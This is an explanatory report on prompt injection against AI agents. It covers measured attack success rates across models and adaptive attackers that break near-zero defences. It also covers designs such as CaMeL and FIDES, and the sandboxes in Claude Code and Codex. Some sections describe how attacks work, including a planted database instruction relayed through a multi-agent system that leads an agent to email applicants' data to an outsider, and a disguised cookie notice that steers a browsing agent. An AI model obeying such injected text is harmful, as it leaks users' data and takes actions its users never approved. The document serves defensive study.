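The inbox scenario comes from a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, with help from several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents running on 13 models, across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have superseded all of these, so the rates are mostly useful as a baseline.

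Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. The attackers could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker who emails a stranger's assistant would have neither advantage.

But other rules lowered the rates. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened, so an agent that did the harm and then mentioned it was scored as having resisted. The total also includes every exploratory attempt by beginners. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, after seeing how the agent had responded, and about 13% of those succeeded. So "upper bound" is a little strong, because a skilled attacker who doesn't care about concealment could probably succeed more often than the average.

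Two other results from the competition remain more relevant than the rates. Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant pace, with no sign of running out. Some strategies also worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, so an attacker who finds a good approach on one model may be able to reuse it on another.

### Training and detection

Developers have two main ways to lower the rates. They can train the model on tasks that contain planted instructions and reward it for doing what the user asked. They can also put detectors around the model.

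Anthropic uses both, and describes the detectors in its system cards, the testing reports it publishes with its models. "Probes" inspect the results that tools return and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that checks the model's outgoing tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic argues that an attack must get past both. The second check helps, but the two may not fail independently, since an attack that disguises its purpose well might fool both. The probes are also the same sort of control as the classifier that failed to stop the EchoLeak email.

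### What changed during 2026

Anthropic's computer-use tests show the improvement most clearly. The agent operates a graphical interface by looking at the screen, and an attacker gets up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's summary of the February system card. The next two rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, and the last row comes from its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. All the models used extended thinking, and none had protection specific to injection.

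| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

The attacker may have changed between cards, so small differences mean little. Anthropic treats Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 as tied here. But a fall from 17.8% to well under 1% in about half a year is large.

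A perfect score can go out of date quickly. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. By July, Anthropic was reporting that attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts, or 17.44% with extended thinking turned off. The attacker had probably improved, since a newer model is unlikely to be that much less resistant.

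In July the news site The Decoder reported the year's most quoted result, that attacks on Opus 5 had failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, where the agent reads web pages containing injections. That result applies with auto mode on. With auto mode and the probes off, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, affecting 11 of the 129 scenarios. No customer has that configuration, because Anthropic's browser product always runs at least the probes, but the comparison shows how much the detectors contribute to the zero.

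Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of browser attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5. With auto mode, none succeeded against Mythos 5. More capable models are evidently not always harder to mislead, and the competition also found only a weak link between capability and resistance.

Zero out of 129 is also compatible with a small real risk. If such attacks could break 2% of similar scenarios, a test of 129 would still find no successful attacks about 7% of the time. The September tests, on 110 scenarios, make luck a less likely explanation. With auto mode on, no attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 again, and one succeeded against the older Fable 5. However, professional testers had developed the September attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well attacks developed against auto mode itself would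 work.

Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), an unsigned blog post, says the weakness is in text that users paste in themselves. This is plausible, because an employee who copies the supplier's email into the chat window sends it as part of their own message, and a model that has learned to resist instructions in tool results may be less likely to resist them there.

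In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a similar improvement in Haiku 5.5, a model meant for quick, repetitive work. Gains in cheap models matter because companies use them for bulk jobs such as sorting mail, where nobody checks what the model reads. Anthropic has replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), so even the September figures are one version old.

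### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Gray Swan has turned its competitions into a benchmark that allows some comparison between developers. It replays attacks that worked on several models and estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in the July version to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks in the September version.

| Model | Developer | July version | September version |
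|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best of the other developers' models in September, and most of the rest scored between 24% and 53%. Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with a single attempt, a higher rate than they achieved against Opus 5 with 15 attempts in the same test.

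The rates in the two columns can't be compared with each other. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between them, partly because the attacks were newer and perhaps partly because the set-up had changed. This evidence therefore doesn't support ranking Gemini 3.7 Flash above GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models' makers have also since released newer ones.

Comparisons within a column have problems too. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection-specific safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. If anything, this puts Claude at a disadvantage. But all of these figures come from Anthropic's system cards, and Anthropic chose which tests to publish. Dziemian and colleagues also mention that Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks that worked on that developer's models. Training on those attacks should make a model better at resisting later attacks of the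 same kind, but it's hard to know how much it helps against other kinds.

Still, a tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too big to explain this way. The choice of model substantially affects how often an injection works.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts then corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt, and an attacker would need roughly 515 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

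Several tests report both a single-attempt rate and a rate after many attempts, so we can use the same formula to check whether attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

| Test | After one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
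| Opus 5, July benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost exactly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates attackers' success every time. For Opus 4.6, it predicts a 79% attack success rate within eight attempts, but reaching that rate took up to 200.

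Scenarios differ in difficulty, which is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts will break about 40% of the scenarios. They actually break about 10%, because more attempts don't help in the other nine.

In the July computer-use results for Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The average of 0.54% therefore combines a rate of about 7.5% in that scenario with zero in the other thirteen.

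Many tasks may be safe against an attacker with hundreds of tries, but a company can't easily tell whether its own agent resembles the thirteen stronger scenarios or the weak one. If its daily work looks like the weak one, the 0.54% average would badly understate its risk.

The table also doesn't account for what an attacker learns between attempts, because the Gray Swan benchmark replays existing attacks. An attacker who studies each failure and adjusts may have a much better chance of succeeding on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

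### Attackers who practise

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences against injections and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its own rules). The defences included special prompts, extra training and filters, and most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers designed attacks specifically for each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

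A developer has to publish a defence before anyone attacks it, so the attacker can always study the finished product. A test that replays old attacks leaves out the step where the attacker studies the defence.

Models have become much better at resisting injections unaided since that paper, whose defences were mostly additions to models that resisted poorly. Developers also now test models with attackers that learn. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns against relying on fixed tests, and it has used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which trains on the test scenarios against earlier models before attacking the new one.

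In September, Anthropic published results from a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows its success rate against models with extended thinking, over 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

| Model | Older Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
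| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The model that had looked nearly immune in July failed nine times out of ten against a better attacker. The probes stopped about four fifths of those attacks, but an attacker with 200 attempts still got through in every scenario. The central finding of *The Attacker Moves Second* seems to hold for much better models than the ones the paper tested.

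The Fable 5.1 row includes answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, because a misuse classifier sends requests that look like hacking to that model instead. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in this test. Attacks succeeded only on those requests, and not on any of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

A precaution against one danger had therefore increased another, at least in coding, though the handover made no noticeable difference on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

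The zero for Fable 5.1 itself is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the classifier decided which requests reached the newer model, and those it let through may have carried milder attacks. Customers also get the whole system, including the older model, whatever the product is called.

### Whether a low rate is low enough

Willison quoted Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and finding this more exciting than any of its other scores. His excitement is reasonable. If the retailer gets one hostile email a month, and each has a 0.2% chance of misleading the agent, it can expect one successful attack about every 42 years. Companies let employees read email even though employees probably fall for phishing more often than that.

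At the same 0.2% rate, a firm that provides assistants to ten million people would see 20,000 successful attacks a month if each person got one hostile email a month. The successes probably wouldn't be spread evenly over time. Because every customer's assistant runs on the same model, the firm might see no successful attacks for months, then one email that works on almost every assistant.

People disagree about whether these rates are acceptable mostly because they expect different attackers. Anthropic regards its stronger Shade test as highly permissive because the attacker practises on the same scenarios it will face and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every failure. That argument is a good one when the agent is in-house and outsiders never see it.

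It is weaker for a popular product, because anyone can install the same coding agent, running the same model, and practise on it at home, where nobody monitors failed attempts. An attacker still won't know what the victim will be working on or exactly what else the agent will have read. The success rate for a determined attacker therefore lies between 0.2% and 91%, a range too wide to be very useful to someone deciding whether to connect an agent to the company's bank account.

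OpenAI conceded last December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The 2026 results are consistent with that and with the NCSC's view that resistance comes without a guarantee. A company that wants a guarantee has to look to designs that prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions.

The model can reasonably serve as the main boundary where a successful injection would be only a nuisance. An agent that sorts newsletters or summarises public web pages, with no private data and nothing important to change, is probably safe enough with a good current model, and the improvement since February has made more jobs like that worth giving to an agent. But better resistance makes successful attacks rarer without reducing the most damage one could do. An agent holding a token like the one PocketOS left in a file could still delete the company's production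 data if a single injection worked.

Companies can measure the risk in their own set-up. Dziemian and colleagues released the software behind their competition, without most of the attacks, so that others can test agents with their own attacks. Testing an agent in the harness and with the tools the company actually uses would give a better estimate of its risk than any vendor's average. That estimate would still be only a minimum, because real attackers may be more skilled than the company's testers.

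## CaMeL: keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

CaMeL is a design in which the model that picks an agent's actions never sees the supplier's email, whereas in an ordinary agent that model has already read it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. A model turns the user's request into a complete plan before the agent opens anything else, and ordinary software then carries out the plan, so an instruction in an email comes too late to add a step.

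CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model, here called the planner, can use tools but reads only trusted text. Untrusted text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The system stores whatever this second model extracts in a named slot, which the planner can refer to ("display summary 1") without reading its contents.

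This is fairly close to a parameterised query, because the structure of the command is fixed before the untrusted data arrives. It also lets a later step use the contents of the email without exposing them to the model that chooses the steps, which the retailer couldn't do with two separate sessions.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that the CaMeL researchers found in this scheme. An attacker who can't add a step may still be able to change a slot's contents. If the slot holds the address for a confidential document, that change could send the document to the attacker. CaMeL therefore also tracks where the contents of each slot came from.

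### Sending Bob a document

In the CaMeL paper's example, an employee asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The employee mentions that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The planner sees this request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short computer program. In plain English, the program is:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
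2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from the notes.
3. Have the quarantined model extract the name of the document.
4. Fetch the document with that name from the company's drive.
5. Send that document to that address.

The interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, carries out these steps and calls the tools. It can insist on the form of an answer, so step 2 has to return an email address and can't return a paragraph of instructions. It also attaches a label to every value, recording the value's sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, a looser use of the word than Saltzer and Schroeder's unforgeable ticket. For Bob's document, they might look like this:

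| Value | Where it came from | Who may have influenced it | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | The employee's request | The employee | Nobody needs to |
| The meeting notes | A file on the drive | Anyone who can edit the notes | Anyone who can open the notes |
| Bob's address and the document's name | The notes, through the quarantined model | Anyone who can edit the notes | Anyone who can open the notes |
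| The document | The drive, under a name taken from the notes | Its own editors, and anyone who can edit the notes | People who can open both the notes and the document |

Everything below the first row is untrusted. Security researchers call this kind of tracking information-flow control, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how labels combine. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol can read and edit one file, and Bob, Carol and Dev can read and edit another. Only Bob and Carol are allowed to receive a summary of both files, but any of the four could have influenced it.

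Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a rule that somebody wrote in advance for that tool. A sensible policy for email is that a message may go out only if its recipient is already allowed to read everything in it, and that otherwise the employee has to approve it. Suppose somebody has tampered with the notes:

| What the quarantined model extracts | What happens at step 5 |
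|---|---|
| Bob's address and the right document, which Bob can already open | The agent sends it |
| Bob's address and the right document, which nobody has shared with Bob yet | The employee has to approve it |
| An outsider's address | The employee has to approve it, and can see that the address isn't Bob's |
| Bob's address and the name of the salary file | The employee has to approve it, unless Bob can open the salary file anyway |
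| Bob's address and an old draft that Bob can open | The agent sends the wrong document |

Willison's original scheme would have allowed the attack in the third row. The second row is awkward because people often send a document because the recipient doesn't have it, so this policy requires approval for a lot of legitimate work.

Willison illustrates CaMeL with a looser policy, under which email may go to any address the user has marked as trusted. If Bob is on the list, this policy would avoid the approval in the second row, but CaMeL would also send him the salary file. CaMeL enforces whichever policy it has, so the policy limits how good the outcome can be.

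### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee, called control-flow integrity, precisely: the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. If the plan contains a choice, such as replying only if the notes mention a deadline, the notes can determine which option is taken but can't add a new one. CaMeL also applies its policies to the data in each call.

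These limits hold even if the quarantined model does exactly what the attacker wants every time. In Bob's example, the attacker would control only the address and the document name. No step opens the customer list, and nothing in a slot can become a step. The last step still has to satisfy the policy, which checks labels that the quarantined model can't change. So the limits don't depend on anyone noticing the attack, or on whether the model's attack success rate is 0.2% or 91%.

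Like Hardy's compiler, and unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL plan has separate lines to which someone can attach separate authority.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **The request contains only the user's own words.** If the employee pastes the supplier's email into it, the planner reads the attack directly.
- **The tool descriptions are honest.** The planner reads those as well.
- **The tools do what they are supposed to do.** If a plan calls a skill that secretly copies files, the skill copies them.
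- **The labels are right.** Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, for example, and concede that people may have shared it more widely.
- **The policies cover the harmful cases.** Without any policies, the outsider in Bob's example gets the document.

CaMeL doesn't protect the user from a bad plan either. Even without an attacker, the planner may misunderstand the request and write a step that deletes the wrong file.

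### The AgentDojo test

Researchers usually test such designs on *AgentDojo*, a simulated environment with 97 tasks in four settings: an office with email and files, a bank account, the chat service Slack, and travel booking. The attacker controls some of the text that tools return. The agent runs each task once without an attack and once with each of the attacker's goals for that setting, for a total of 629 attacked runs in the original version and 949 in a later one. The test measures how many tasks the agent completes and how often the attacker succeeds.

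Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared several defences on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the last row of this table contains its published figures, while the first two come from their own runs:

| GPT-4o with | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
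| A model that removes suspicious text from tool results | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

The set-ups differ, so the gap of about 29 points between the first and last rows is only a rough estimate of how much CaMeL reduces task completion, but the reduction is large. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Under attack, the undefended agent completes slightly fewer of the user's tasks than CaMeL does, because it often carries out the attacker's task instead.

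This table alone isn't enough to justify choosing the filter in the middle row over CaMeL, even though the filter is simpler, completes more tasks and let no attacks through. Bhagwatkar and colleagues take their own result as evidence that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak, and the same filter let through 16% of attacks on another benchmark. A filter that blocks every attack in a test may still fail against attackers who adapt, as *The Attacker Moves Second* found. The explanation for CaMeL's zero doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried.

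AgentDojo has since become even less informative about strong models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 without a defence on a version of it, and none of the 949 attacks succeeded. They warn that this result does not show the model is immune to stronger attacks. The benchmark is now more useful for measuring how much legitimate work a defence prevents than how many attacks it stops.

### Six design patterns

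CaMeL is the most elaborate of a family of designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The group, which includes three of CaMeL's authors, thinks general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each design restricts what the agent can do.

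| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as linking a customer to their last order, and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice | Get their own document misclassified |
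| Dual LLM | The planner handles the contents of slots without seeing them | Change what is in a slot |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Change what is in a slot, within any policies |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer, so a customer can't talk a sales chatbot into a discount | Influence the database search made from the request |

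Many jobs need only one of the simpler patterns. The retailer's original request has three fixed steps: read the email, summarise it, and run the script. A plan-then-execute agent could carry out these steps. The supplier's email could not make the agent open the customer list, but it could still make the summary false.

The second pattern can allow more harm than its short description suggests. In one of the group's examples, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change the message sent in the user's name.

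### FIDES

In May 2025, Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published FIDES, a close relative of CaMeL. FIDES uses the same kind of labels, but its planner chooses one action at a time, like an ordinary agent. Trusted results go straight to the planner, and FIDES hides a result in a slot only if showing it would make the conversation less trustworthy. In a list of emails, for instance, the planner might see the dates but only slots in place of the message text.

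CaMeL relies mainly on two policies. The first permits a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The second permits information to go only to people who are allowed to read it. Developers can adjust the first policy for each tool, for example by requiring a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while letting its text come from a web page.

FIDES can also handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds. Suppose an employee asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add it to the calendar. The planner needs only a yes or no from the emails, and FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer in that form. A yes or no carries one bit of information and a choice among eight options carries three, which is too little to contain an instruction. The developer can then let the planner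 act on such answers while still keeping free text away from it. An attacker could still use an email to get a false meeting added to the calendar.

With GPT-4o and its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. The benchmark's software counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and rejected all three. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could open the slots and continue the task. Weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, FIDES completed about 52% of tasks, close to CaMeL's result, compared with 82% for an undefended agent. A basic agent under the same policies completed only about 41%, because once it read an untrusted email, the policies blocked much of what it needed to do next. This version of FIDES didn't include the restricted answers, which might have helped with some tasks.

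By default, FIDES checks its policies before tool calls and treats an answer to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, data left Copilot through a displayed answer, so a developer who kept that default could repeat the leak. Costa and colleagues note that the checks can cover answers too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include answers in their principle and give embedded links as an example of a dangerous output.

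### What plans and labels cannot settle

Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on data the agent has yet to read. Of those, 16 are in the banking and Slack settings, and many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. CaMeL can handle such a dependence when the planner foresaw it and wrote it into the plan as a choice. It can't handle "do whatever is on my to-do list", or the retailer's harder request to fix whatever the supplier is complaining about. FIDES also refuses many of these tasks, and its designers count that as correct behaviour, though the employee who wanted the bill paid may disagree.

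The second difficulty is writing policies. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that someone has to specify policies for each new tool, which becomes impractical when there are many outside skills. Nobody is going to write policies by hand for the 68,312 skills in Wu and colleagues' sample. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL, and admits to being partial because it builds on his own work, but he is nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. If the policies are too strict, users also face a stream of approval requests.

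CaMeL also checks each tool call against policy only when the plan reaches that call. A plan with several actions can therefore stop halfway, with some changes made and others not. *CaMeLoT* (September 2026), a successor, is designed to verify the plan before it runs.

False content is even harder to defend against. Qu and colleagues divide agent security into four properties and credit CaMeL with fully enforcing two of them, that actions come from the user's instructions and that data goes only where it is allowed to go. It doesn't enforce the other two, that tools behave as declared and that untrusted text doesn't distort the agent's judgement. If a researcher asks an agent to review a paper full of self-praise, the review may be too favourable, even though the agent followed its plan and violated no policy. Labels can't fix this, because the agent has to read the paper to judge it. A company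 that uses an agent to compare suppliers' bids has the same problem.

Finally, information can leak through what a program does, not only through what it sends. Suppose a plan sets a note to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a confidential file mentions a merger. If the file doesn't mention one, the line that changes the note never runs, so the note never gets the confidential label. Anyone who later sees the "no" can infer that the file doesn't mention a merger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) identifies this kind of gap in CaMeL's tracking. Costa and colleagues concede a similar one in FIDES, where an outsider who can watch the order of tool calls might infer something from it, and they exclude timing leaks from their model.

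One such leak reveals a single bit, which seldom matters, but twenty could identify one possibility among about a million. However, the attacker doesn't write the plan and so can't choose the questions. For most companies, this is a much smaller worry than the policies. Costa and colleagues considered closing the gap and concluded that this would require forbidding nearly all outgoing actions once an agent had read anything confidential.

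### Screens, teams of agents and small models

Several groups have tried to extend CaMeL to harder settings in 2026. One is agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, which is a problem because CaMeL's planner isn't allowed to see it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner anticipate what might appear and write a branch for each possibility. Their plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo.

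Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the agent completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt with CaMeL, and 62 (57%) within five. The paper's summary gives the 57% figure, which assumes someone can tell which of the five attempts worked. CaMeL used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. The equivalent system based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step.

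The guarantee is also weaker when an agent works by clicking on a screen. An email policy can depend on who the recipient is, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, so Foerster and colleagues ran their system without data policies. They showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to the attacker's website without the agent departing from its plan, which included closing cookie notices. Two extra checks, one on the page's code and one by a second model, both failed against some attacks.

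CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without data policies. A user asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its message to a third agent. The third agent treats the coordinator's messages as its user's requests, so its planner read the planted instruction as trusted text, and the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any such hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data.

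Their repair splits each message between agents into a trusted instruction and a set of sealed values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data returned by a tool. On their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the repair.

The same study has the best evidence on whether CaMeL is becoming more practical. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, protecting each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The repair lowered the share for those two by less than one further point. Costa and colleagues had also found that FIDES did better with a stronger reasoning model. This makes sense, since the planner has to write a correct program for data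 it can't see. But these figures understate the loss, because the study used no data policies, which would have stopped some legitimate work too.

CaMeL works less well with small models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran CaMeL on 15 openly available models, 13 of them small enough for a laptop or a cheap server. The models completed 24.9% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL, against 59.4% with no defence, and used about 94,000 tokens per run instead of 28,000. With one model, 68% of runs never produced a working program. Even so, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded.

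Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, a stricter design that uses fewer tokens. Before the agent reads anything, CapLite fixes the list of changes the agent will make, and every recipient, amount or destination has to appear word for word in the user's request. Ordinary code derives these rules from the tools' technical descriptions, so nobody has to write policies. No attack succeeded, and CapLite used about 17,000 tokens per run while completing slightly more tasks than CaMeL. But it would ask the employee to confirm Bob's address before sending him the document, because the address appears only in the notes.

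A less restrictive design can complete more tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks and blocked all 629 attacks. SecureClaw, which keeps the usual loop of acting and then looking at the result, completed 59 tasks and let four attacks through. Which is better depends on what the agent can access. Four successful attacks in 629 may be acceptable for an agent that books restaurants, but are probably too many for one that handles a company's payments.

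These benchmark results don't show how long a company's staff would spend on labels and policies, or how many approvals an ordinary working day would involve. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) at least measures the approvals. Its planner, PRUDENTIA, takes the policies into account when choosing its steps, and needs a person's help less often than planners that take a policy into account only after it blocks a step. In Bob's case, such a planner might look for his address in the company directory before trying the notes.

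Better planning probably won't recover all the work lost to enforcement. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined how the arrangement of agents and tools affects this loss. Balancing direct communication against isolation reduced it, but only up to a point. The study suggests declassification as the next step, which means deliberately lifting a label once someone has decided the data is safe to use.

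## Claude Code and Codex: limits on files, network and approvals

Unlike CaMeL, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, don't separate planning from reading, so a comment in a stranger's code can influence which command the model runs next. Both companies instead limit what commands can do, mainly with a sandbox, an execution environment in which the operating system restricts files, processes and network access. The limits apply while a command runs, regardless of why the model chose it.

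### What each sandbox allows by default

According to Anthropic's current documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the two sandboxes work like this on a developer's own computer:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On from the start | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The project folder, a temporary folder, and any folder the developer adds | The same |
| What commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | Files generally, unless the developer restricts reading |
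| Where commands can connect | Nowhere until someone approves a destination | Nowhere, because network access is off |
| Enforcement on macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Enforcement on Linux | bubblewrap, with seccomp optional | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Enforcement on Windows | Only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows | Codex's own Windows sandbox, or WSL2 |

Seatbelt is part of macOS. Bubblewrap is an open-source Linux tool that gives a program a restricted view of the computer's files and network, and seccomp limits the system calls a program can make to the Linux kernel. Claude Code and Codex enforce their limits in nearly the same way, but Claude Code users, unlike Codex users, have to turn the sandbox on. Until they do, Claude Code's commands run with the developer's full access, and protection depends on the person or software that approves them.

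Claude Code can also run commands without a sandbox when the developer didn't intend it to, because this is the default if a program the sandbox needs isn't installed. A setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead, and companies can impose that setting on their developers.

By default, both products put few limits on which files an agent can read. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files that hold passwords and keys. OpenAI requires approval for edits outside the project and for network access, but doesn't list reading as an action that needs approval. Developers can restrict reading further in both products. For example, OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature that can stop commands from reading a project's environment files, where developers often keep secrets.

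### Installing a package and running the tests

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, with the sandbox on, to add a library for handling dates and then run the project's tests.

1. Claude Code starts the package manager inside the sandbox. Every program that the package manager launches has the same limits, including any installation script that the library's author wrote.
2. The package manager has to download the library from a public registry. It has no direct route to the network, so it connects to a proxy, a go-between program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the registry's name with a list of approved destinations. The list starts empty, so somebody has to approve the registry the first time.
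3. The package manager saves the library in the project folder. If it also tries to save a copy elsewhere in the developer's home folder, that fails unless the developer has added the location.
4. The tests run in the project folder. They don't need the network, so they finish without a prompt.

Codex handles the task in much the same way, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that package managers and test runners inherit its limits. But network access is off, so Codex has to ask for it at step 2. Developers who tire of this can turn it on permanently. Codex has a proxy too, but it's a separate setting, and turning on the network without it gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that developers using the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers can use a ready-made list of sites that supply common packages, and can restrict the kinds of web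 request as well as the destinations.

This is egress control, and it protects the developer even if the library is malicious. The library's installation script could read a private key from the home folder, but couldn't send it to an unapproved server.

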